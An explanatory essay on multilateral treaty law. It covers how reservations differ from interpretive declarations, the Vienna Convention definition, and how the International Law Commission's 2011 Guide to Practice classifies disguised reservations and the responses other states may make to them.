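# Interpretive declarations and disguised reservations in multilateral treaties

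## What reservations and interpretive declarations are

A reservation is a statement by which a state, on joining a treaty, tries to exclude or change part of what the treaty requires of it. An interpretive declaration explains how a state understands its obligations under the treaty but does not change them. States attach both to multilateral treaties (those among three or more states), and they often word the two so similarly that other governments, and sometimes courts, have to work out whether a statement is a reservation or an interpretive declaration.

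Suppose a treaty on a toxic chemical contains this article: "Each party shall destroy its stocks of the substance within five years." On joining, one state declares that it understands "destroy" to include chemical breakdown as well as burning. A second declares that it understands "stocks" to exclude whatever its armed forces hold. The first declaration clarifies which methods count, and the state must still destroy all its stocks. The second exempts military stocks, although the article has no exception for them. It is a disguised reservation because it reduces the obligation but is presented as an interpretation of the text. If the rest of the treaty dealt only with commercial producers, however, the second state's interpretation might be correct, and its declaration would then not reduce its obligation.

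### How a state joins, and where its statements go

States usually join a treaty in two steps. A representative signs the text, and later, often after a vote in parliament, the government ratifies it by sending a formal instrument that declares the state's consent to be bound. A state that did not sign can usually accede, which has the same result in one step. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules on how states make, interpret and end treaties. It defines ratification, accession and two less common procedures, acceptance and approval, as international acts that establish a state's consent to be bound.

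The domestic vote on a treaty is separate from the international act of ratification, even where national law also calls the vote "ratification". The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), from which governments negotiated the Vienna Convention, strongly emphasized this distinction because people confuse the two. The Commission is the UN body of jurists that codifies and develops international law. Ratifying a treaty also does not always bring it into force. The United Kingdom deposited its ratification of the Vienna Convention on 25 June 1971, but the Convention did not enter into force until 27 January 1980, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980).

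The instrument goes to the depositary, the government or organization that keeps the treaty and handles the paperwork between the parties. For many treaties this is the UN Secretary-General. Reservations also go to the depositary. Under the International Law Commission's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), the state must put a reservation in writing, and the depositary checks that it is in proper form and passes it on to the other states as soon as possible. A state that makes a reservation when signing must normally confirm it when ratifying.

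Some treaties contain a no-reservations clause, an article that forbids reservations to the whole treaty or to named parts of it. Negotiators tend to want one where the obligations depend on each other and exempting one party would upset the bargain for the rest. Alain Pellet, the French lawyer who led the International Law Commission's later work on the subject, gave two examples in his 1998 report to the Commission. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, prohibits reservations in Article 27 but does not prohibit interpretive declarations. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also prohibits reservations, but expressly allows declarations that do not "purport to exclude or to modify the legal effect" of its provisions for the state making them.

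### The Vienna Convention's definition

Article 2(1)(d) of the Vienna Convention, which the commentary chapter *Article 19 Formulation of reservations* reproduces, defines a reservation as "a unilateral statement, however phrased or named", that a state makes when signing or joining a treaty and "whereby it purports to exclude or to modify the legal effect" of certain provisions as they apply to that state. The definitions in use before 1969 were much the same.

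Two parts of this definition matter most. "However phrased or named" means that a state cannot avoid the rules by giving its statement another title. "Purports" means that the test is the effect the state seeks, whether or not the law allows it. A reservation that the treaty forbids is therefore still a reservation, though an invalid one. Otherwise, a clause prohibiting reservations would never apply to any statement.

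Article 19 permits reservations subject to three limits. A state may not make a reservation that the treaty prohibits. If the treaty allows only specified reservations, a state may not make any others. In all other cases, it may not make a reservation that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. *The Vienna Conventions on the Law of Treaties*, a commentary edited by Corten and Klein, gives the same three limits in the wording of a related 1986 convention, which extends them to international organizations.

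### What the Convention leaves out

Neither the Convention nor the 1986 convention has any rules on interpretive declarations. The drafters knew about the problem, but Pellet (2010), in *Fifteenth report on reservations to treaties*, reviewed their records and concluded that the first special rapporteurs (members appointed by the Commission to prepare its work on a topic) had overlooked it completely. That slightly overstates the case, because in 1956 Gerald Fitzmaurice excluded declarations of understanding from his definition of a reservation, unless they implied a change in the substance of the treaty. His successor, Sir Humphrey Waldock, made the same distinction in 1962.

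Governments wanted the Commission to say more about interpretive declarations. Japan raised the distinction between these and reservations in its comments on the Commission's draft, and Britain assumed that a later report would deal with statements of interpretation. Waldock responded in 1965, conceding that interpretive declarations "remained a problem". He proposed that if a declaration amounted to a reservation, the articles on reservations would govern it, and the other states could accept or reject it. If it did not purport to vary the treaty's legal effect for the state that made it, the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation would apply. Waldock doubted that declarations needed their own provisions, since the legal significance of such a statement "must always depend on the particular circumstances in which it is made". Some members of the Commission, including Alfred Verdross and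 Roberto Ago, disagreed with this approach.

Waldock's answer is sound, but it settles only what follows once a lawyer has classified a statement, and it offers no method for classifying it. Pellet's 1998 report to the International Law Commission also identified a gap in the second half of the answer. Waldock rejected a Japanese proposal to define interpretive declarations on the ground that they were a matter of interpretation. He then maintained that they could not count as part of the context when someone interprets the treaty, although context was the most obvious place for them in the rules of interpretation.

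The question came up again at the Vienna conference that adopted the Convention. Hungary proposed widening the definition of a reservation to cover any statement purporting to exclude, vary "or to interpret" a provision, which would have brought every interpretive declaration under the law of reservations. Australia, Sweden, the United States and the United Kingdom opposed treating the two alike. Waldock, who attended as expert consultant, warned in 1968 that states usually chose an interpretive declaration precisely to avoid being "enmeshed in the network of the law on reservations". He meant this as a reason to keep the categories apart, and it is a good one for states that only want to explain their position. But states that want an exemption without the trouble of a reservation have the same motive for choosing a declaration. The drafting committee dropped the Hungarian amendment, and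 a Mexican delegate's request that the Convention at least specify the legal effects of declarations also failed.

Scholars disagreed about whether interpretive declarations are reservations. Frank Horn, whose survey of the literature Pellet quotes, found three camps. Ian Sinclair and others held that the two categories never overlap. Christian Tomuschat wanted to treat all interpretive declarations as reservations. A third group would treat a declaration as a reservation only if the state made its interpretation an absolute condition of joining the treaty, which is now called a conditional interpretive declaration.

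### The Guide to Practice

The International Law Commission took the subject up again in 1993. *Reservations to treaties*, its summary of the project, lists among the reasons the "ambiguous answers" that the existing conventions gave on how to tell reservations from interpretive declarations. The Commission appointed Pellet special rapporteur in 1994. In 1995 it decided to produce a guide for practitioners and leave the text of the Vienna rules unchanged.

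Pellet expected to finish in three or four years, and recalls in *The ILC Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (Pellet, 2012) that he thought he had been handed "a gentle little topic". The work took him eighteen years and seventeen reports. The Commission sent out a questionnaire, which 33 states and 26 international organizations had answered by July 2011, according to *Reservations to treaties*, a chapter of the International Law Commission's report for that year. On 11 August 2011, the Commission adopted the Guide to Practice by consensus. The Guide contains 179 guidelines with commentaries and runs to some 630 pages.

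The Guide is not binding, as the Commission intended from the start. Pellet argued that new treaty rules would have bound only the states that accepted them, leaving two regimes for reservations side by side. In its introduction to the Guide, the International Law Commission (2011) calls it a "toolbox" and explains that the guidelines differ widely in legal force. Some restate rules that already bind every state. Others repeat rules from the Vienna Convention that certainly bind its parties but perhaps no other states. The rest propose how the law should develop or only make recommendations. The Commission chose not to label each guideline because they varied too much and the categories were too hard to separate. A government that dislikes a guideline can therefore argue, sometimes correctly, that it is only a proposal.

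The commentaries carry less weight than the guidelines, though the Commission regards them as an integral part of the Guide and an "indispensable supplement". In practice they matter a good deal because they contain the cases and the reasoning, and indicate where the Commission doubted its own solution. Pellet acknowledges a weakness in the Guide's authority, which is that only a handful of members, most of them from the Western group of states, took an active part in the working group that settled the final text. Consensus in the full Commission partly makes up for this. The Guide is still the most thorough treatment of the subject, and lawyers have no comparable starting point on interpretive declarations, which the Vienna Convention does not address.

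The Guide defines an interpretive declaration as a unilateral statement, again "however phrased or named", by which a state or an international organization "purports to specify or clarify the meaning or scope" of all or part of a treaty. The main difference from the Vienna definition of a reservation is that the statement purports to specify or clarify rather than to exclude or modify. A reservation is also, by definition, made when signing or joining the treaty, while the definition of an interpretive declaration does not specify when it is made.

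In a 1965 Commission debate that Pellet quotes, a member named Yaseen observed that a state making a reservation accepts the treaty's general meaning but wants something different for itself, whereas a state making an interpretive declaration believes its reading is right for everybody. In the invented treaty, the state that describes how it will break the chemical down would presumably be content for every party to do the same, while the state that keeps its barrels might not want every other army to keep theirs.

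A valid reservation can change a state's obligations under the treaty, but an interpretive declaration cannot. Pellet concludes that a state making such a declaration bears the risk that its interpretation is wrong. If the treaty turns out to mean something else, the state must comply with that meaning, and it is in breach if it has been acting on its own interpretation. Much of the rest of the Guide covers how to classify actual statements as reservations or interpretive declarations and how other states may respond to them.

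### Why a state might prefer the word "understanding"

States have used both devices for as long as multilateral treaties have existed. In an early example from 1815, Britain declared that its alliance with Austria, Prussia and Russia bound the allies to a common effort against Napoleon, but did not bind Britain to continue the war to impose a particular government on France. The American scholar William Bishop considered this a reservation, while Pellet thinks it was an interpretive declaration.

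It is hard to measure how common reservations and interpretive declarations are now. Pellet's 1998 report to the International Law Commission tabulates those that thirty states listed in reply to the questionnaire, and the entries add up to 316 interpretive declarations and 351 reservations. Pellet rightly gave the table no scientific value. It shows 28 declarations and no reservations for the United States, even though, according to the same report, the United States still maintained a reservation to the Genocide Convention at the end of 1996. The figures suggest at most that declarations are about as common as reservations.

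Labels do not help much either in telling reservations from interpretive declarations. The United States alone has used "understanding", "statement", "proviso" and "explanation" alongside "declaration" and "reservation". According to the official American account, an understanding clarifies the treaty without limiting its international operation. But when a Senate committee chairman asked how a declaration differed from an understanding, an Under-Secretary of State replied that the difference was very subtle, adding, "I am not sure that it amounts to anything".

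Many of these statements have an innocent purpose, such as reassuring a government's own parliament. The US Senate attached understandings to a 1929 convention on safety at sea because some people feared for the Seaman's Act, an American law of 1915. Mexico used declarations to record positions it had taken in negotiations, including those for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments want to show that a treaty fits their domestic law, but declarations made for this purpose can go beyond interpretation. France declared that Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects minorities, is "not applicable so far as the Republic is concerned". Pellet lists this among the interpretive declarations, but on its face it excludes an article.

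He also says, more bluntly, that some states present a declaration as interpretive to get around a treaty's ban on reservations. Denmark reported the same tendency in its reply to the questionnaire, and added that states sometimes chose the interpretive form even when they could have made a reservation, because it looked "nicer".

Adding a no-reservations clause to the invented treaty gives the second state a reason to disguise its reservation as an interpretation. The state can give up its military stocks, stay outside the treaty, try to persuade the other parties to rewrite the article, or add one sentence beginning "understands". Every other party would immediately see that an open reservation violated the clause, but they may not notice the problem with an understanding. Pellet's report describes states that choose the milder name in the hope, "often successful", of misleading their partners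 about what they intend. The name gives no legal protection. If the statement is an interpretation and the interpretation is wrong, the state must still destroy every barrel, and if it is a reservation, the treaty forbids it. In practice, though, the army keeps its stocks until another party or a court raises the point.

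## How the International Law Commission classifies a statement

The first part of the International Law Commission's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* gives governments a way to show that another state's "understanding" is a disguised reservation. The Commission provisionally adopted most of the relevant guidelines, with commentaries, in 1999 and revised their wording for the final text.

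### The basic test

Under guideline 1.3, the character of a statement depends on "the legal effect that its author purports to produce". A statement meant to exclude or modify the legal effect of treaty provisions is a reservation, while one meant to specify or clarify their meaning or scope is an interpretive declaration.

Governments seldom explain what they intend a statement to do, and the International Law Commission observed in 1999 that they sometimes take pains to disguise it. The final version of Guideline 1.3.1 therefore starts from the text. The reader interprets the statement in good faith, gives its words their ordinary meaning in light of the treaty, and identifies the author's intention "therefrom", meaning from the words. The 1999 draft had a separate sentence requiring "due regard" for the state's intention when it made the statement, which left more room for evidence from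 outside the text.

The Commission's method for classifying a statement closely resembles the Vienna Convention's method for interpreting treaties. The Commission did not adopt the Vienna method in full because a reservation is the act of one state, not an agreement between states. It was also cautious because of a 1998 ruling by the International Court of Justice in a fisheries dispute between Spain and Canada. The Court held that the Vienna rules apply only by analogy to the declarations by which states accept its jurisdiction, which are also one-sided statements.

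The main practical difference concerns preparatory work. When a treaty's text is ambiguous, an interpreter can consult the records of the negotiations. The equivalent for a declaration would be the internal papers of the ministry that wrote it, but a legal adviser in another government usually has only the statement and the treaty. Courts have occasionally consulted such papers. The Commission advised against doing so routinely, because governments do not always publish them and other governments could hardly be required to find them.

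The Commission also considered whether the test should be subjective (what the state meant to say) or objective (what the state did). It called this "a spurious alternative", because a state's purpose shows in the effects its statement would have. The reader should therefore imagine the state carrying the statement out, and "the decisive criterion lies in the effective result". In the invented chemical treaty, suppose the second state acts on its declaration, and after five years its commercial stocks are gone but its army's stocks remain. If the article covers all stocks, the state has done less than it promised, and its statement was a reservation even if the ministry didn't think so. The first state, which wanted to use chemical breakdown, has no stocks left, so its statement was not a reservation.

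### What the name is worth

Under guideline 1.3.2, the phrasing or name of a statement "provides an indication of the purported legal effect", but it is not decisive, because the Vienna definition covers reservations "however phrased or named". Japan proposed in the 1960s that a statement should count as a reservation only if the state expressly called it one, and some scholars also thought it better to take states at their word. The International Law Commission recognised that this approach was simple and would stop states from manipulating names, since each would be bound by the label it chose, but neither states nor courts have followed it.

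The Commission's examples show that a statement's name is weak evidence of its legal character. France and Monaco used identical terms about Article 4 of the convention against racial discrimination, but Monaco presented its statement as a reservation, while France said it was only recording its interpretation. Poland and Syria declared in the same words that they did not consider themselves bound by a paragraph of the convention on crimes against diplomats. Poland called this a reservation and Syria called it a declaration. If names were decisive, the paragraph would have bound Syria but not Poland. Cambodia used the verb "declares" twice when it accepted the convention on the International Maritime Organization. When Britain, Norway and Greece asked what the statement meant, Cambodia replied that the first part was political and the second was a reservation.

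A label carries more weight when a state calls some statements reservations and others declarations in the same instrument, because the contrast then looks deliberate. The Commission included a sentence to this effect in its 1999 draft but dropped it from the final guideline. The scholar D. W. Greig, whom the 1999 commentary quotes, argued that fairness requires giving names some weight. A finding that a statement is a reservation puts the other parties at a disadvantage. A state that called its statement a declaration and later argued in court that it had been a reservation would profit from its own mislabelling. Greig thought that in exceptional cases the other parties could hold the state to its original label through estoppel, the rule against going back on a position on which others have relied. The argument is a good one, but it works only against the state that chose the name. That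 state cannot use it to make other governments treat its reservation as a declaration.

### Limits and substitutes

Guideline 1.1.1 covers the most common form of disguise. It classifies a statement as a reservation if a state makes it on joining a treaty and purports by it to limit the obligations that the treaty imposes on that state. At the Vienna conference, Sweden and Vietnam had tried to add "limit" and "restrict" to the definition of a reservation, but the conference saw no need, since restricting an obligation is one way of modifying it. The International Law Commission admitted that the guideline states the obvious, but thought that a guide, unlike a treaty, could do so.

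The guideline is useful when a state words its statement as though it concerned other parties' obligations. East Germany declared that it would pay its share of the Committee against Torture's expenses only for activities within the competence it recognized the Committee as having. This increased what the other parties had to pay, and some writers discussed such statements as a special class of "extensive" reservations. The Commission saw no need for a special class, because whenever one party reduces its own obligations, the others lose something the treaty entitled them to.

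A state that tries to give the other parties new duties, found neither in the treaty nor in general international law, is proposing to extend the treaty rather than making a reservation. In 1999 the Commission took this view of Israel's attempt to add the Shield of David to the emblems that the Geneva Conventions recognize, because the Conventions' existing provisions would have stayed the same.

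Guideline 1.1.2 covers statements in which a state proposes to meet an obligation in a different but equivalent way. Under the Food Aid Convention of 1971, the parties agreed to give developing countries set annual amounts of wheat and other grains. When Japan signed, it reserved the right to give rice instead, including rice grown in developing countries outside the convention, or agricultural materials if a recipient asked for them. This aid might have helped just as much, but Japan's statement is still a reservation because the treaty specified how the parties were to provide aid and Japan substituted its own method.

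If a state offers to perform an obligation in a different way that amounts to less than the treaty requires, its statement limits its obligations and guideline 1.1.1 applies. If the alternative amounts to more, the state has taken on an extra commitment, and the statement is not a reservation. In 1999 the Commission left each party to judge equivalence and to settle any disagreement peacefully. The final wording makes that question less important, because it covers performance that differs from the treaty's but that the state considers equivalent. Proving that the alternative is as good therefore does not make the statement an interpretation. For example, if a treaty requires parties to destroy their stocks of a chemical and a state offers instead to seal its barrels in concrete, the state is making a reservation even if it can show that nobody could ever get the chemical out.

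### Conditional declarations

Some states join a treaty only on condition that their interpretation of it holds, while others simply offer an interpretation. Donald McRae drew this distinction in a 1978 article in the *British Year Book of International Law*, which the International Law Commission quotes at length. A state that makes a "mere interpretative declaration" accepts that a tribunal may later reject its view, whereas one that makes a "qualified interpretative declaration" accepts the treaty only if its interpretation stands, whatever a tribunal might conclude. The Commission adopted the distinction but replaced "qualified" with "conditional", since "qualified" means little in French.

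Under the International Law Commission's definition, an interpretive declaration is conditional only if the state makes its consent to the treaty depend on a specific interpretation. The United States made a mere interpretive declaration when it signed a protocol on nitrogen oxides and said it understood that nations would "have the flexibility to meet the overall requirements" by the most effective means. France's declaration on Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone was clearly conditional, because France would treat the agreement as void between itself and any party that contested the declaration. Few declarations are so explicit, and some of the Commission's other examples are debatable. Turkey complained that terms such as "widespread" and "long-lasting" in the convention on environmental warfare lacked clear definitions, and reserved the right to interpret them itself until they were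 defined. The Commission counted this declaration as conditional, even though Turkey did not give a specific interpretation.

Sometimes the condition becomes clear only when other states object. India attached a declaration to its ratification of the convention creating what is now the International Maritime Organization. France protested that India was claiming a right to interpret the convention alone, and West Germany protested that India might later take measures contrary to the convention. India took part without a vote while the matter was open. In 1959, India explained at the United Nations that it had made a declaration of policy and not a reservation. In March 1960, the organization's Council noted that the declaration had no legal effect on the interpretation of the convention, and considered India a member.

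The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2582nd meeting* (1999) shows that members disagreed on 4 June about whether conditional declarations are reservations. Pellet said that such declarations looked and behaved like reservations in many respects, but that the state was trying to impose a meaning on its partners, not to change the treaty's effect for itself. Giorgio Gaja replied that a state which rules out every reading but one modifies, to that extent, how the treaty applies to it, and he wanted the Commission to say so. Ian Brownlie doubted that these statements belonged to the "tribe of reservations" at all, because reservations usually operate within a treaty that already binds the state, whereas this kind of condition concerns whether the state becomes bound. Constantin Economides placed them in between, and pointed out that they achieve nothing unless the other states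 accept them.

Under the final text, conditional declarations "are subject to the rules applicable to reservations", which settled the practical question without addressing the theory. The best reason for this rule is that if a state's consent depends on its interpretation, the other parties need to know by the time it joins, and they need an opportunity to respond. A state can make a mere declaration at any time because such a declaration binds nobody else. Chusei Yamada objected to the time limit on conditional declarations in the 1999 debate, arguing that governments were handing traditional civil service work to independent agencies and private bodies, and might want to make such a declaration years after ratifying. Robert Rosenstock answered that a late declaration could have no legal effect on states that rejected it, and that the declaring state's obligations to them would not change.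 In a later Commission debate, another member agreed that conditional declarations had to meet the conditions for valid reservations, but said that timing might still be an issue.

If the rules on reservations apply, a clause prohibiting reservations should apply too. A state that makes an entirely reasonable reading a condition of joining a treaty with such a clause would then be worse off than a state that offers a doubtful reading without making it a condition.

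### Implementation and choice

Guideline 1.5 puts several other kinds of statement outside the Guide, and two of them are easily confused with reservations or declarations. The first, covered by guideline 1.5.2, is a statement about how a state will carry out the treaty at home. The US Senate agreed to the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the "interpretation and understanding" that any amendment would come back to the Senate, and that the United States would leave the agency if an amendment took effect after the Senate had refused it. The American government told the other parties that this concerned only its own constitutional procedures. Despite its name, the statement did not interpret the agency's statute.

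States can also limit their obligations through statements that appear only to describe domestic arrangements. When Sweden ratified a European convention on cooperation between local authorities across borders, it named the Swedish authorities that the convention would cover. It later told the International Law Commission that it had also meant to exclude others, such as parishes, which are local public bodies under Swedish law. The Commission thought this was probably a reservation. The 1999 draft of guideline 1.5.2 covered statements made "without purporting as such to affect" the state's rights and obligations towards other parties. The final version is stricter: it covers only statements made "without affecting" them, so it no longer matters whether the state meant only to inform.

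Some treaties let a party accept an additional obligation or choose between provisions. Under guideline 1.5.3, a statement making that choice is not a reservation, even if the state attaches restrictions to the additional obligation. For example, the Statute of the International Court of Justice lets states accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and a state that accepts it for only some disputes has still taken on an obligation it could have declined. By contrast, a state that uses a clause allowing it to exclude a provision is making a reservation under guideline 1.1.6, although one that the treaty authorizes. One can tell the two apart by asking whether the obligation would have bound the state if it had made no statement.

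### When the treaty forbids reservations

Under Guideline 1.3.3, a statement about a provision to which the treaty forbids reservations "shall be presumed not to constitute a reservation". The statement is still a reservation if it purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of the treaty's provisions for its author.

Pellet introduced the draft at the meeting of 4 June 1999. According to the International Law Commission's records, he reasoned that one does not presume states act in bad faith, so if a treaty prohibits reservations, one assumes in principle that its parties respect the prohibition and that their statements are not reservations. He called this an indication, and probably even a presumption, that evidence could overturn. Calling a statement "interpretative" did not put it beyond challenge.

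Peter Kabatsi of Uganda objected to the whole approach, saying that where a treaty specifically prohibited reservations, a state should only be able to accept the treaty or refuse to be bound by it, and the Guide should not be based on the idea of a third choice. Raul Goco of the Philippines then explained why governments look for a third choice. He said a state might not want the notoriety of staying outside a well-known treaty, such as the ban on anti-personnel mines, and an interpretive declaration lets it join and read the text in its own way without going as far as a reservation.

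Pellet replied that Kabatsi had "reasoned as a legal expert". In practice, he said, states made reservations even where the treaty prohibited them, and the Commission had to classify those statements. He considered them impermissible reservations.

Pellet was right that the Guide needed a rule for statements made under treaties that ban reservations. Kabatsi's position is correct about what a state may do, and the guideline's second sentence gives effect to it, since a statement that cuts back an obligation is still a reservation and the treaty still forbids it. But his position does not help a government that has just received a doubtful "understanding" and must decide whether the other state has accepted the treaty or tried to change it. If Kabatsi meant to exclude all declarations, he also went too far, because a ban on reservations does not by itself stop a state from explaining how it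 reads an article.

Still, Pellet's two arguments are in tension, since the presumption relies on states obeying bans on reservations and the exception exists because they do not. The presumption would be a poor prediction of how states behave, and the International Law Commission's 1999 commentary itself contains evidence that states disobey these bans. Egypt, for instance, made late "declarations" to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which prohibits reservations, and Finland responded that they "appear to be reservations in nature". Denmark's reply to the questionnaire also supported this view.

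The Commission's commentary gives two reasons for treating a doubtful statement as an interpretive declaration rather than a reservation. The first comes from the 1957 *Lake Lanoux* arbitration between Spain and France, in which the tribunal held that bad faith is not presumed, as a general principle of law. This principle governs how to treat other governments, and it applies even if many of them act in bad faith. The second reason comes from Greig. If a forbidden reservation might invalidate a state's whole acceptance of the treaty, reading the statement as an interpretation protects the state from accidentally ceasing to be a party, which is usually in the other parties' interest too.

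Much of the remaining debate concerned the word "impermissible". Guillaume Pambou-Tchivounda thought it too weak and suggested that the Commission treat a false interpretive declaration as null and void or as non-existent. Pellet thought calling the declaration non-existent went too far, and he was also uncomfortable about settling the validity of reservations in a chapter on definitions. Teodor Melescanu asked who would decide that a statement was impermissible, and Pellet answered that each state would judge for itself. The final guideline omits the word, so it classifies the statement and leaves the consequences to later parts of the Guide.

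Economides secured another change. Pellet's draft presumed that a statement made under such a treaty was an interpretive declaration. Economides pointed out that it might equally be a statement of general policy or a piece of information, and the chairman, Zdzislaw Galicki, had the same doubt. The adopted text therefore presumes only that the statement is not a reservation, and the reader still has to work out what it is.

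In practice the presumption matters only in doubtful cases. Suppose the chemical treaty prohibits reservations, and another government has to classify the declaration on military stocks. It starts by presuming that the declaration is not a reservation, then compares it with the article and the rest of the treaty. If an annex provides for inspections of army depots, the treaty clearly covers military stocks, and the presumption is rebutted. If the annexes mention only factories and traders, the declaring state's reading is at least arguable, so the presumption stands and the declaration counts as an interpretation.

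That result does not make the reading correct, and if the reading is wrong, the army must still destroy its barrels. The guideline does not specify how clear the purpose of excluding or modifying must be to rebut the presumption, so two careful lawyers could set that threshold differently.

### The circularity problem

Deciding whether a statement clarifies or modifies a treaty obligation requires already knowing what the treaty means. That meaning is often what is in dispute, so the Commission's test cannot settle an argument about how to interpret a provision.

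At the 1999 meeting, Yamada gave an example of an ambiguous term. Article 8 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects trade union rights, including the right to strike, but allows states to restrict these rights for members of the armed forces, the police and the state administration. When Japan ratified the Covenant, it declared that it understood "the police" to include its fire brigade. Firefighters had once belonged to the Japanese police and still had the same status in labour law. If "police" in Article 8 can cover a fire service of this kind, Japan clarified the word. If it means only officers who enforce the law, Japan made a reservation, because it denied the right to strike to workers who have it under the Covenant. Reading the declaration more closely does not settle the question, because the answer depends on what "police" means in the Covenant.

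Suppose Japan had used the same form and opening words to declare that it understood "the police" to include the drivers of private bus companies. No ordinary meaning of "police" includes bus drivers, and they are not soldiers or state officials either, so it would be clear without a court ruling that the statement took away a right. The test works well when the term is clear, even if the state insists that it is only interpreting.

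In two footnotes to its 1999 commentaries, the International Law Commission came close to conceding that the classification of a statement can depend on how the treaty is read. One footnote concerns Japan's statement about supplying rice under the Food Aid Convention, the standard example of a substitute performance. The Commission noticed that the Convention did not strictly limit the grains to wheat, but assumed "for the sake of argument" that it did. Without that assumption, rice might be one of the "other grains", and Japan's statement about rice would be a correct reading of the article. Only the part about agricultural materials would still offer a substitute.

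The other footnote concerns a statement by Poland and several other socialist states that the rule on immunity in the Convention on the High Seas applied to all ships that a state owned or operated. The Commission wrote that this was a reservation if customary law already gave all such ships immunity, and otherwise an attempt to add something to the treaty. The classification therefore depended on a rule outside the treaty, and the Commission declined to say which view of customary law was right.

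The Commission classifies a statement by its "effective result" rather than by what the state believed. Under a test of belief, Japan's statement would be a declaration, possibly a mistaken one, if Japan sincerely thought that firefighters were police, and nobody would have to interpret Article 8 to classify it. Only a state that knew it was departing from the text would be making a reservation. The Commission has good reason not to use that test, since governments do not admit to knowingly departing from a treaty. But applied strictly, the objective test would make every mistaken interpretation that favours its author a reservation, because each would reduce what the state does under the treaty. That would leave hardly any room for the honest but wrong declaration, although Pellet's account of declarations, in which the state bears the risk of error, assumes that such declarations exist.

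The guidelines fit together better if a statement is compared with the range of meanings the text can reasonably bear, rather than with the single meaning a court would eventually choose. A reading within that range would then be a clarification, even if a tribunal later preferred another, and a reading outside it would be a modification. This makes the test easier to apply, because it requires knowing only which interpretations are arguable. It also gives the presumption in guideline 1.3.3 a sensible purpose, which is to protect arguable readings. Yamada said something similar when Rosenstock questioned him. According to the International Law Commission's record, he said that a declaration remained interpretive as long as it was "within the scope of the original treaty".

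That reduces the circularity but does not remove it, because governments also disagree about which readings are arguable and tend to find their own more reasonable than others'. Where no court has jurisdiction, each state decides for itself, as Pellet told Melescanu. Two governments can carefully apply the same guidelines to the same sentence, and one can classify it as a declaration while the other classifies it as a forbidden reservation.

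## How other states can respond, and what follows

Courts seldom rule on a doubtful "understanding", so the other parties to the treaty usually have to judge it first. Under the Guide to Practice, they can approve an interpretive declaration, oppose it, or treat it as a reservation. Most of the time they do nothing, and the legal effect of that depends on whether the statement was really an interpretive declaration or a reservation.

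### Approval, opposition and recharacterization

Guidelines 2.9.1 to 2.9.3 define the three responses. A state approves a declaration by expressing agreement with its interpretation, and opposes it by expressing disagreement, which can include offering a different interpretation. It recharacterizes the declaration by purporting to treat it as a reservation. In the invented chemical treaty, a government that thought burning was the only reliable way to destroy the substance would oppose the first state's statement about chemical breakdown. The same government would more naturally recharacterize the second state's exemption for its army's stocks, on the ground that it was not an interpretation.

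States hardly ever approve interpretive declarations. *Thirteenth report on reservations to treaties* (Pellet, 2008) surveyed the practice and found two examples, one of them lukewarm. In one, Norway took note of a French statement about a protocol on pollution from ships, on the understanding that it was a declaration and not a reservation.

Opposition is a little more common. Syria declared that Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, which concerns treaties obtained by the threat or use of force, also covered economic and political coercion. Britain replied that this did not reflect what the Vienna conference had decided, since it had dealt with such coercion in a separate declaration. Other governments respond with their own interpretation. When five Latin American states made declarations on signing the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, Italy responded that a ship carrying such waste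 needed no permission to pass through a territorial sea.

Conditional acceptance of a declaration also counts as opposition. Poland declared that it would treat people to whom it had granted asylum as Polish nationals under the European Convention on Extradition. Germany accepted this only on the understanding that Poland could still extradite them to countries other than the one they had fled. Pellet classed such replies as negative because the responding state replaces the original interpretation with its own.

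Opposition to an interpretive declaration has a weaker effect than an objection to a reservation. A state that objects to a reservation may prevent the treaty from entering into force between itself and the reserving state, but a state that disagrees with an interpretation cannot do this. Pellet proposed the word "opposition" for this reason, although governments often write "objection" for both.

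States often recharacterize declarations as reservations, and many of these cases concern declarations that rank the treaty below national law. Bangladesh declared that it would apply an article of the Convention on the Political Rights of Women in line with its constitution, and Sweden replied that this was in substance a reservation. Germany responded similarly when Malaysia made part of the convention on crimes against diplomats subject to Malaysian legislation, and when Tunisia declared under the Convention on the Rights of the Child that it would adopt no law conflicting with its constitution. These declarations are fairly easy to challenge because they do not explain what any word in the treaty means.

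Under guideline 2.9.4, any party to the treaty, or any state entitled to become one, may respond in any of the three ways. It may do so at any time because, as Pellet pointed out, interpretation continues for as long as the treaty does. The Guide recommends responding in writing and giving reasons, which may persuade the declaring state to revise or withdraw its statement. It is a little odd that the Guide does not also recommend that the declaring state give reasons. Pellet had argued that declarations usually contained their reasons already, and the International Law Commission left that recommendation out after an indicative vote in 2009.

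### What silence means

A state that receives notice of a reservation has twelve months to object, or until it joins the treaty itself if that is later. If it says nothing in that time, it counts as having accepted the reservation under guideline 2.8.2. Waldock defended this rule in 1962, arguing that a state should not be able to keep its relations with the reserving state unclear indefinitely by staying silent.

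Silence about an interpretive declaration has no such effect. Guideline 2.9.9 bars inferring approval from "mere silence", and guideline 2.9.8 bars presuming opposition. Waldock's concern doesn't arise here, because the declaring state is a party to the treaty whatever the others think of its interpretation. Silence is also poor evidence of what a government believes, since a silent government may agree with the declaration or may think the interpretation too weak for any tribunal to adopt.

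In exceptional cases, the Guide allows approval or opposition to be inferred from a state's conduct, taking all the circumstances into account. Pellet's 2008 draft would have gone further by allowing silence to amount to acquiescence "in certain specific circumstances". He could not specify those circumstances in advance, but he quoted the commission that drew the border between Eritrea and Ethiopia in 2002. It looked for conduct by one party that revealed its view of the law, knowledge of that conduct by the other party, and a failure to reject it within a reasonable time. If the second state in the chemical treaty reported its army's barrels as exempt every year for a decade, and the other parties formally approved each report, those parties would find it hard to argue later that they had never accepted its reading.

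Under the two rules on silence, a government has to classify a statement before it can know what effect its silence will have. Suppose the chemical treaty allows reservations, and a foreign ministry treats the second state's "understanding" as a mere interpretive declaration and does not respond. If the statement was in fact a permissible reservation, the ministry's state has accepted it after a year. The freedom to recharacterize a statement at any time does not fully solve this problem. States almost always combine a recharacterization with an objection, and Pellet concluded that the combined statement must meet the twelve-month limit for objections. After that, the government can still call the statement a reservation, but its objection will not have full effect.

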